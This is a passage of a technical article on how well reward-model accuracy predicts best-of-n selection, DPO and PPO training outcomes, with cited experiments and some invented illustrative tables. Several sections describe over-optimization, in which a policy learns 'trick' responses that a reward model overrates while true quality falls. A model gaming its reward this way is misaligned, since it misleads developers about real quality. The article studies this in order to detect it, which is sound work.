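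Under this model, B's two-point lead over A makes a useful difference. B's correlation is 0.64 and A's is 0.59, so B's gain from best-of-n is about 8% larger. A would need about 22 responses per prompt to match B's gain with 16.

Sampling more responses is a poor substitute for accuracy because $E_n$ grows slowly, from 1.77 for 16 responses to 2.34 for 64. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, trained a model to predict which of two machine-learning programs would score higher when run. Using the same normal model, they calculate that a judge with an accuracy of 0.615 must choose from 907 candidates to match a judge with an accuracy of 0.794 choosing from 8. Their trained model reached 0.794 on a test set that shares some programs with the training data, but 0.715 on pairs of entirely new programs. Replacing 0.794 with 0.715 in the calculation reduces the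 907 candidates to about 100.

The formula can also be far too optimistic. Accuracy is averaged over all pairs of responses, but best-of-n picks the response with the highest score. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain a trick that earns the highest score despite being terrible. Only 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so the trick lowers accuracy by at most 0.02. But best-of-16 would pick a trick response for 15% of prompts, and best-of-64 for 47%. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out more generally that a low error rate on pairs doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected true reward. It also questions whether a numerical "true reward" exists if people only supply comparisons.

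### Allowing for noisy labels

So far the labels have been perfect. To include disagreement, assume that each annotator perceives the true difference in quality plus some independent noise. Let $\lambda$ be the correlation between the true and the perceived difference. The differences that two annotators perceive then have a correlation of $\lambda^2$, because only the true part is common to both. The same formula therefore applies to their agreement rate:

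$$a = 0.5+\frac{\arcsin(\lambda^2)}{\pi}.$$

The invented test set's agreement rate of 0.73 gives $\lambda^2 = 0.66$ and $\lambda = 0.81$. The correlation between the reward score and an annotator's perceived difference is $\rho\lambda$, and an observed accuracy of 0.70 implies that it equals 0.59. A's correlation with true quality, $\rho$, is therefore $0.59/0.81 = 0.72$.

| Observed accuracy | $\rho$, perfect labels | $\rho$, 73% agreement | Best-of-16 gain, perfect labels | Best-of-16 gain, 73% agreement |
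|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.04 | 1.28 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 1.54 |

A correlation of 0.72 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.76 on noise-free labels, but the correction for uniform label errors gave 0.80. The uniform correction assumes that annotators mislabel obvious comparisons as often as close ones. In the normal model, most of their errors are on close comparisons, where the reward model's accuracy is near chance anyway, so these errors lower its measured accuracy less and the correction is smaller. The normal model also gives a lower accuracy ceiling, 0.80 instead of 0.84.

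The agreement rate also has sampling error. As it rises across its interval from 0.68 to 0.78, A's correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.67. "Quality" in this calculation means whatever annotators prefer once their individual noise is averaged out, including any mistakes they share.

### Ranking language models with a mediocre judge

A reward model can be unreliable on single comparisons and still tell which of two language models people prefer, because random errors cancel over many comparisons. Suppose people prefer the stronger of two language models 60% of the time, and a reward model matches their choice in 68% of comparisons, with errors that strike at random. It then picks the stronger model's response with probability

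$$0.60\times 0.68+0.40\times 0.32 = 0.536.$$

The stronger model still leads, but its distance from 50% has shrunk from 10 points to 3.6. With about 740 comparisons, a share of 0.536 is 1.96 standard errors above 0.5. With human votes, 96 comparisons would give the same result. An 80% chance of detecting the lead takes about 1,510 comparisons with the reward model and 194 with human votes. Using the reward model takes almost eight times as many comparisons, but it can score them without waiting for human votes.

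This helps explain how a reward model with modest accuracy can still rank language models well. On the human votes collected by Frick and colleagues (2024), the reward model Athene-RM-70B had an accuracy of only 0.666, but its ranking of the 20 language models had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. Spearman's correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, and for 20 language models, 0.93 means that positions typically differ by about two places. Each language model took part in about 1,600 comparisons on average, enough for much of the random error to cancel.

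The 0.93 is a Spearman correlation, and LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) cautions that this measure ignores uncertainty in the rankings. Swapping two adjacent language models lowers it by the same amount whether they are practically tied or clearly different.

### Errors that don't cancel

Reward models with similar accuracy can differ in how well they rank language models. In the same results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and Eurus-RM-7B had accuracies of 0.624 and 0.620, but their rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.65. If all errors were random, the two would have ranked language models about equally well, so Eurus's errors must have favored some language models over others. Length is a likely reason. When people preferred the shorter response, Eurus was right only 40% of the time, compared with 55% for Skywork.

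Reward model A shows how this can happen. In the earlier breakdown, it was right on 82% of comparisons where the longer response won and 52% where the shorter one won. Imagine a long-winded language model whose responses are always longer than its rival's, and which people prefer only 45% of the time. If A's two accuracies stay the same, it picks the long-winded model's response with probability

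$$0.45\times 0.82+0.55\times 0.48 = 0.633.$$

Reward model A ranks the wrong language model first by a wide margin, despite an accuracy of 0.655 on these comparisons. A judge with the same accuracy but random errors would give the long-winded model a win rate of 48% and get the order right. With 10,000 comparisons, A's interval for that win rate would be 0.633 ± 0.009, so collecting more data would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

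The more recent *DualEval* ranked 18 language models by reward scores alone and compared the results with Arena's public leaderboards. Arena's reward model had an accuracy of 0.715 on the "other expert questions" and a rank correlation of 0.87. The public Skywork model had almost the same accuracy on math, 0.708, but a rank correlation of only 0.54. This isn't a clean experiment, because the accuracies come from just 200 and 120 comparisons in different domains, and Arena's model had the advantage of training on the same kind of votes that determine the leaderboard. Even so, the gap in rank correlation is hard to explain by random errors.

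### AutoEval

Arena now uses a reward model to publish provisional scores for new language models before enough people have voted. Its system, AutoEval, works in four steps:

1. Sample real prompts with pairs of responses from live voting.
2. Have the new language model answer the same prompts, replacing one response in each pair.
3. Score both responses with the reward model and convert the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new model's response.
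4. Combine these fractional votes with the human votes on other language models and compute the usual Arena score.

To test this, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score language models released later. The rank correlation between these scores and the live results was above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 language models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the two were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. Even the live votes couldn't separate models within 5 points of each other.

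These differences are small, since a 10-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 51.4% of votes that aren't ties. In its account, Arena doesn't give the reward model's accuracy on single votes. It reports only that the model predicts preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading language models used as judges. The test is strong evidence that the reward model's errors largely cancelled for the language models released in those months. But Arena ran the test itself, and the errors might not cancel for a language model trained to score well under a similar reward model. Arena labels the provisional scores and updates them once enough human votes have arrived.

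### Easy comparisons and close ones

An overall accuracy of 0.70 doesn't mean that the reward model has a 70% chance of being right on every comparison. For scores with independent normal noise, *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) gives the accuracy at a quality gap $\Delta$ as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2}}\right),$$

where $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two scores and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is below $z$. The table applies this to a reward model with an overall accuracy of 0.70 and perfect labels. Gaps are in standard deviations of quality among responses to a prompt.

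| Quality gap | Accuracy at this gap | Share of random pairs with a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 97% |

Accuracy therefore depends on the test responses as well as on the reward model. If a policy's responses varied half as much in quality and the noise stayed the same, this reward model's accuracy would fall from 0.70 to 0.61. If they varied twice as much, it would rise to 0.81.

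Real reward models needn't follow this pattern. Here are three invented ones with the same overall accuracy.

| Reward model | Closest 60% of comparisons | Widest 40% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate everywhere | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Normal noise | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Guesses on close comparisons | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The last one would be excellent for removing bad responses from training data but useless for choosing between two good ones. The one that is equally accurate on all pairs is better at fine distinctions, but it scores a clearly worse response higher 30% of the time.

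Lee and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern when they sorted program pairs by their model's confidence. The model was 95.2% accurate on the 38% of pairs it was most confident about. Its overall accuracy was 79.4%, which implies about 70% on the rest. Confidence isn't the same as the true gap, but unlike the gap, it is available for every new pair.

Two language models can answer a difficult prompt equally well or very differently, so a difficult prompt does not necessarily produce a close comparison. Frick and colleagues report that Athene-RM-70B's accuracy was nearly the same on easy prompts (0.669) as on hard ones (0.664).

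In some pairs, the two responses are equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) counts a reward model as correct on such a pair only if it gives both responses the same score. Accuracy is then the average of success on unequal pairs (discriminative ability) and success on equal pairs (specificity), weighted by how common each type is. If 20% of pairs are equal, a reward model that is right on 87.5% of unequal pairs and never gives equal scores has an accuracy of 0.70. A model that is right on 75% of unequal pairs and half of the equal ones has the same accuracy. Ordinary preference accuracy leaves out equal pairs, so it can't show whether a reward model gives different scores to equally good responses.

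### Calibration

A reward model's Bradley–Terry probabilities can show which comparisons are close if they are calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90% probability are right about 90% of the time. To check calibration, the developers group the held-out comparisons by predicted probability and count how often the reward model is right in each group. The table shows invented results for A, treating all predictions in a group as having the same probability.

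| Comparisons | Predicted probability | Share right | Predicted probability if all scores were tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of comparisons the model gets right, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin. It is 0.015 for A's actual scores and 0.16 for the tripled ones, although the accuracy is 0.700 in both cases.

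Developers can often correct this overconfidence by dividing all score differences by one constant, called the temperature, which they fit on separate data. Lee and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.086 on 250 pairs, so their model needed little correction. A well-calibrated model can still provide little information. A reward model that gives each of its choices a probability of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities can't separate easy comparisons from close ones.

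The meaning of a calibration error also depends on what the predicted probabilities are compared with. Li and colleagues report an error of only 0.01 to 0.03 for *DualEval*'s predicted preferences, but they measured it against probabilities computed from reward scores rather than human votes. The result shows that *DualEval* reproduces the reward model's preferences well, but it doesn't show that 70% of people would agree with a preference predicted at 70%.

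Calibration is useful when developers act on the probabilities, for example by sending uncertain comparisons to people or adding up fractional votes as AutoEval does. It matters much less for best-of-n, because tripling all scores changes the probabilities but not which response scores highest. This probably helps explain why Wen and colleagues found that calibration error correlated far less with best-of-n results than accuracy did (rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.66).

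## Whether higher accuracy leads to better selection and training

If a reward model's scores are quality plus random noise, reward model B's two-point lead in accuracy over A makes its gain from best-of-16 about 8% larger than A's. But real reward models also make systematic errors, and training changes the policy instead of just choosing among its responses. Since 2024, several groups have used reward models of known accuracy to select responses or train policies, then measured the quality of the results.

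### How DPO and PPO use the scores

Unlike best-of-n, direct preference optimization (DPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) both change the policy, but they rely on the reward model to different degrees.

DPO trains the policy on pairs of responses. The labels can come directly from people, or the developers can have a reward model score a batch of responses and pair a high-scoring response $y^+$ with a lower-scoring one $y^-$. For each pair, training minimizes

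$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy lowers this loss by making $y^+$ more probable relative to $y^-$ than it was at the start. In this version of DPO, the reward model scores responses only once, before training begins.

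PPO uses the reward model throughout training:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them, and the developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the score it expected for that prompt. The difference is called the advantage.
4. It makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but limits how much the policy can change in one update.
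5. The updated policy writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

PPO gives the policy far more chances than DPO does to find responses that the reward model scores too high, because in PPO the policy keeps generating new responses and learning from their scores.

### Ten reward models and a known truth

It's hard to measure how much a policy has truly improved, because nobody has a perfect measure of quality. In October 2024, Wen and colleagues got around this by using a reward model as the truth. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and measured how often each of the other nine agreed with it on comparisons from RewardBench, which gave 90 combinations.

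They also used each reward model for best-of-n and for PPO. If $J$ is a policy's average true reward, their outcome measure is

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)},$$

where the policy $\pi$ comes from the imperfect reward model and $\pi^*$ comes from applying the same method to the true one. If using the true reward model raises the average reward by 2.0 points and using the imperfect one raises it by 1.5, the result is 0.75.

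| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Pairs of reward models in the right order | 83% | 73% |

The last row follows from Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Someone who always chose the more accurate of two reward models would have picked the one with the better PPO outcome about 73% of the time. Some of these pairs have large gaps in accuracy, so the success rate for a two-point gap is probably lower. Reward models with similar accuracy had widely varying outcomes.

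Wen and colleagues also checked how highly the most accurate reward model's policy ranked. For each of the ten choices of truth, they divided 1 by that rank, and the average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. A policy that always came second would get 0.50.

Real reward models may be harder to compare than these ten, which differed only in how many labels had been flipped. Those from different developers also differ in their base models and training data, so they probably make more varied kinds of errors. The 90 combinations also aren't independent experiments, since they all come from the same ten reward models.

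### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues used 12,190 human votes to compare nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained with a different reward model. For each prompt, the preferred response was the one the reward model scored highest, and the rejected response came from a randomly chosen rank.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Arena score of the trained policy |
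|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.666 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.646 | 1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.624 | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.621 | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.610 | 1173 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.606 | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.593 | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.591 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.566 | 1173 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 before training, with an interval from 1168 to 1187. Four of the nine policies scored slightly lower after training, but the differences are within sampling error. The best policy gained 38 points, which means it would win about 55% of votes against the untrained model, excluding ties.

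The two most accurate reward models trained the two best policies. Among the other models, accuracy predicted policy quality poorly. OffsetBias was 3 points less accurate than the smaller Skywork model, but its policy scored 24 points higher.

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the Arena scores better than any of their other measures on the human votes, and they report a correlation of 0.77. To see how precise that is, we can use Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation $r$ from $n$ reward models into a roughly normal quantity:

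$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error of } z=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

For $r=0.77$ and $n=9$, $z$ is 1.02 with a standard error of 0.41. The 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.22 to 1.82, which converts back to correlations of 0.22 to 0.95. So accuracy might predict the outcome of training almost perfectly or hardly at all. Narrowing the interval to about 0.65 to 0.85 would take 67 reward models. The 12,190 votes make each policy's score more precise, but they don't increase the number of reward models.

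The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models. The correlation between the overall accuracies and the Arena scores in the table is 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the Athene models. There's no good reason to leave them out, but the drop shows how much two reward models can matter in a sample of nine.

How well a reward model ranked language models was almost unrelated to the results of training. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 language models better than any other reward model, but the policy trained with it did no better than the untrained one. This makes sense because random errors largely cancel in a ranking, whereas DPO trains on every pair in which the reward model chose the wrong response.

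Among these strong reward models, accuracy on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. When Frick and colleagues used each reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompts, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. That's plausible, but an increase of 0.03 with nine reward models isn't evidence for it.

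The problem is worse in the correlation analysis that Ma and colleagues published in April 2026, which used six reward models. They report that accuracy on Personalized RewardBench correlates much better with best-of-n and PPO results than accuracy on earlier benchmarks does. With six models, a correlation must exceed 0.81 for its interval to exclude zero, and even a correlation of 0.90 has an interval from 0.33 to 0.99. If they compared rankings of the models instead, the two rankings could differ by at most two swaps of neighbors and still be significantly correlated at the 5% level.

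The benchmark also had an advantage, because Ma and colleagues wrote its preferred responses to satisfy a user's personal criteria and judged the selected and trained responses by criteria of the same kind. This is useful evidence that a test set close to the intended use predicts results well, but it doesn't show that the benchmark would predict results on other tasks.

### Where more accuracy stops helping

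Malik and colleagues ran a best-of-n experiment with 113 reward models. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and used each reward model to choose among them. The prompts came from seven tests of math, code, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the responses they chose was 0.87. If the reward models were independent, the interval would run from 0.82 to 0.91. It should be somewhat wider because many of them share base models and training data, but this is still much stronger evidence than nine reward models can provide.

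The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues used it to train the same language model with each of 17 reward models and averaged the model's scores over nine tests. The model averaged 54.1 before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The reward models with the lowest scores on RewardBench 2 led to worse results, but between 49.8 and 68.5 the RewardBench 2 score made little difference, and nearly all the reward models in that range brought the language model to about the level of the DPO version.

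So an improvement of almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 had no clear effect on the trained policy. Part of the reason may be that Malik and colleagues tried several training settings and reported the best checkpoint for each reward model. This can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger reward models, because the developers can stop before the policy deteriorates. The nine tests also measure skills more than human preferences, so a reward model might improve a policy's style without changing its test scores.

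Some of the most accurate reward models produced much worse policies when the reward model and the policy had different starting points, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The difference in starting points had the larger effect. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct did badly with the Tulu policy even though both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Weakening the penalty for moving the policy away from its starting model didn't close the gap.

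The same reward models still performed well at best-of-n, so a developer who tested them only that way would have missed the problem. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend using a high-scoring reward model's training recipe with one's own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the reward model itself. They don't establish why the mismatch does so much damage.

### Training seeks out the errors

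Accuracy weights every test comparison equally, but training favors the responses that the reward model scores highest. If some of those responses are bad, a policy's scores can keep rising while its true quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimization and often cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the training objective is the average score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting model. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response the probability

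$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In the earlier example, a trick appears in 1% of the starting policy's responses and lowers accuracy by at most 0.02. If the reward model scores responses with the trick 3 points higher than all others, then after training the trick appears in 17% of responses when $\beta$ is 1, 80% when $\beta$ is 0.5, and more than 99% when $\beta$ is 0.3.

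Best-of-n is a milder form of optimization than PPO. Its KL divergence from the original policy is about $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 responses, 2.5 for 32 and only 5.9 for 1,000. It can also only choose among responses the original policy wrote, whereas PPO can make a rare kind of response common and then build on it. These differences are probably one reason why Wen and colleagues found a weaker link between accuracy and outcome for PPO, especially since they trained with $\beta=0$.

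Even so, best-of-n can go wrong. Wen and colleagues treated one reward model as the true reward, selected answers with the others, and plotted true reward against KL divergence as $n$ increased. When the model with no flipped labels served as the true reward, true reward hardly fell for any of the others. When the model with 15% flipped labels served as the true reward, it fell noticeably for almost all of them. Pairings with similar accuracy could behave either way. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose among up to 32 answers to programming problems, and many of them over-optimized.

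If all of a reward model's errors were independent normal noise, choosing from more responses would never lower quality on average. If quality does fall, that is evidence of systematic errors among the highest-scoring responses.

### Responses move away from the test set

As the policy changes, the reward model has to score responses unlike those in its test set. In the example with the trick, 99% of the final policy's responses could be of a type that made up only 1% of the test set. The measured accuracy would then be nearly irrelevant to the final policy, even though it was correct for the starting one.

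Reward models can lose accuracy even without any optimization. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small judge to decide whether answers to science questions met given criteria. Its score for agreement with GPT-4o's decisions was 0.835 on its usual test set, which contains reference answers and responses from one language model. It fell to 0.741 on responses from two other language models. (This score is macro-F1, explained below, so it can't be read as an accuracy.)

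Wen and colleagues got mixed results from what seems a natural fix, testing the reward model on the policy's own responses. For best-of-n, the correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.64 with those responses and 0.75 with the original RewardBench pairs. For PPO, it was 0.65 and 0.61, a difference smaller than the reported variation.

The quality of the responses in each pair mattered more. For best-of-n, the most informative test pairs contained a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, they contained a very good response and a middling one, presumably because PPO moves the policy towards responses that the starting policy rarely produces. Two random responses from the starting policy will seldom include a very good one, so a test for PPO should sample many responses per prompt and include some of the best.

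The prompts in the test should also match the intended use, at least for best-of-n. In the same experiment, accuracy on math comparisons correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on math, while accuracy on chat and code comparisons correlated at only 0.29 and 0.24. For PPO, the correlation between math accuracy and math results was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of prompt affects the policy's behavior on others.

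### Scores that barely differ

Training also needs something that accuracy ignores, namely a large enough difference between the scores. Imagine a policy that chooses among a fixed list of responses and has one adjustable parameter $\theta_y$ for each. If the probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$, then changing $\theta_y$ changes the average score $\bar r$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

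If all responses have nearly the same score, these rates are all close to zero and the policy learns very slowly. The reward model can still have perfect accuracy, because a pair counts as correct whether the preferred response scores higher by 0.001 or by 3.

Razin, Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). If a policy's responses to a prompt get scores with low variance, training is slow however accurate the reward model is. A less accurate reward model whose scores vary more can produce a better policy in the same amount of time. The variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model may clearly separate one policy's responses and give almost identical scores to another's.

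High variance in the scores is useful only when it comes from real differences in quality. Random scores can also have high variance. Multiplying all scores by 10 increases the variance too, but it has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10, which encourages over-optimization.

Xie and colleagues may have found a real case. For each science question they had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Most of their judges were "probes", simple classifiers that read the internal activations of a frozen language model and estimate the probability that an answer meets a criterion. The reward was the weighted sum of these probabilities. They tested the judges by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over "met" and "not met". They then used each judge to train the same policy and had GPT-4o grade it on 100 reserved questions.

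| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Score of the trained policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| Written yes-or-no verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

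Training with each of the five judges improved the policy, which started at 0.232. But of the five trained policies, the weakest was trained with the judge that had the highest macro-F1, and the second best was trained with the judge that had by far the lowest.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a variant of PPO that depends directly on score differences. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses (four in this case) and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from its own. The standard version then divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.970, 0.971, 0.972 and 0.973 give the same advantages, so differences of 0.001 affect the policy as much as differences of 0.2. If all four scores are equal, the group provides no signal.

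Xie and colleagues looked at eight groups of responses for each judge and found that the 8-billion probe's rewards were almost constant within every group, while the 1.7-billion probe's varied more. They suggest this may explain the weaker policy.

However, the nearly constant rewards could be a result of over-optimization rather than the cause of slow learning. The eight groups came from the end of training, when the policy may already have learned to write answers that the probe scores close to the maximum. Groups from the start of training could help distinguish the two explanations.

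The comparison has other weaknesses. Macro-F1 on single criteria isn't preference accuracy, and a judge can be good at one and less good at the other. Xie and colleagues fitted the probes used in training on fewer labels than the probes used in the main test, so the two columns don't describe exactly the same judges. They also used only one training seed. The gap between 0.643 and 0.506 is probably too large to come from the choice of 100 questions, but another seed might have changed the order.

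### Selecting data across prompts

When developers filter training data by pooling the responses to many prompts, even a reward model with perfect accuracy can select the wrong responses, because its scores needn't be comparable across prompts. Suppose people rate two answers to one prompt 4 and 3, and two answers to another prompt 1 and 0. A reward model that scores the first pair 1 and 0 and the second pair 3 and 2 orders both pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 1.00, but keeping the two highest-scoring answers selects the two that people rated lowest.

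Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with models trained on people's ratings. For each prompt, let $e_j$ be the difference between the score and the rating of response $j$, and $\bar e$ the average difference over the $n$ responses. The usual squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+\bar e^{\,2}.$$

The first part measures errors in the differences between responses to the same prompt. The second measures whether the prompt's average score matches its average rating. One version of each model was trained on both parts and another on the first part alone, using 5,239 prompts with four responses each. Each version then selected 30% of the responses to 1,123 new prompts.

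| Base model | Accuracy, both parts | Accuracy, first part only | Rating advantage of "both parts" in the selected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.734 | 0.742 | 0.095 (0.050 to 0.139) |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.118 (0.072 to 0.160) |

The more accurate version selected worse data at both sizes and with all five training seeds. The less accurate version's advantage of 0.118 is modest on a rating scale of 0 to 4, but it is the opposite of what we would expect from the accuracies.

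In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of some other responses to the same prompt. This leaves the order within every prompt unchanged, so accuracy couldn't change. Before the subtraction, data selected with the reward models had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The subtraction lowered the average rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the worst-affected model, it removed about three quarters of the advantage over random selection.

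Accuracy can still be useful for choosing a data filter. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose among nine reward models and judges by the quality of the data each one selected, the average rating was only 0.04 points higher than when they chose by accuracy. The difference disappeared when they left out 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. A test of selection across prompts is most useful to a developer who has changed the training loss or transformed the scores.

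### Accuracy as a screen

Accuracy is much more useful for ruling out poor reward models than for ranking good ones. None of these results gives a reason to use a reward model with poor accuracy when a better one is available. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, more accurate reward models usually led to better policies. Malik and colleagues found that, when the starting point and prompts matched, the lowest-scoring reward models trained the weakest policies.

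Part of this is a matter of statistics. Suppose accuracy and outcome have a correlation of $r$ over all reward models, and a developer keeps only strong candidates, whose accuracies have a standard deviation $k$ times as large as before. If the relationship is linear with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation among the remaining candidates is

$$\frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}.$$

A correlation of $r=0.87$ drops to 0.66 if the spread in accuracy is halved and to 0.40 if it is cut to a quarter. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose popular, high-scoring reward models, so a weaker correlation was to be expected. Accuracy should also be a weaker guide when comparing A and B, which are only two points apart.

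To choose between shortlisted reward models, developers can start with a best-of-n test. They sample perhaps 32 responses to each prompt from their policy, take the response each reward model scores highest among 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32 of them, and have people or an answer checker grade the selected responses. If quality falls as the number of responses grows, the reward model overrates some bad responses. When comparing two reward models, people only need to judge the cases where the selected responses differ. The test uses the policy's own responses and requires no training, but passing it doesn't guarantee good results from PPO, as the results with mismatched starting points showed.

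The developers can use the same responses for two more checks. They can measure accuracy separately on pairs that include one of the best responses, which matter most for PPO. They can also compute the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt and count how often the scores are almost equal. Both checks are worth repeating with responses from a partly trained policy, where a reward model is most likely to fail.

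If the developers plan to use reinforcement learning, the most informative check is a small training run with the actual policy, prompts and penalty. At regular intervals, they should grade new responses with a measure independent of the reward model. If the reward keeps rising while that measure falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors. Such runs can be short. Training with the 1.7-billion probe took Xie and colleagues about nine hours, using a 4-billion-parameter policy and 1,600 prompts.

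Small runs have sampling error too, so the developers need several seeds per reward model to separate the reward model's effect from chance. They also need enough votes, because with one vote on each of 400 prompts, the interval on a policy's win rate has a half-width of about 5 points. The best policy in the DPO experiment would win about 55% of votes against the untrained model, and detecting a gain of that size with 80% power takes about 660 votes. The difference between policies trained with A and B is likely to be smaller.
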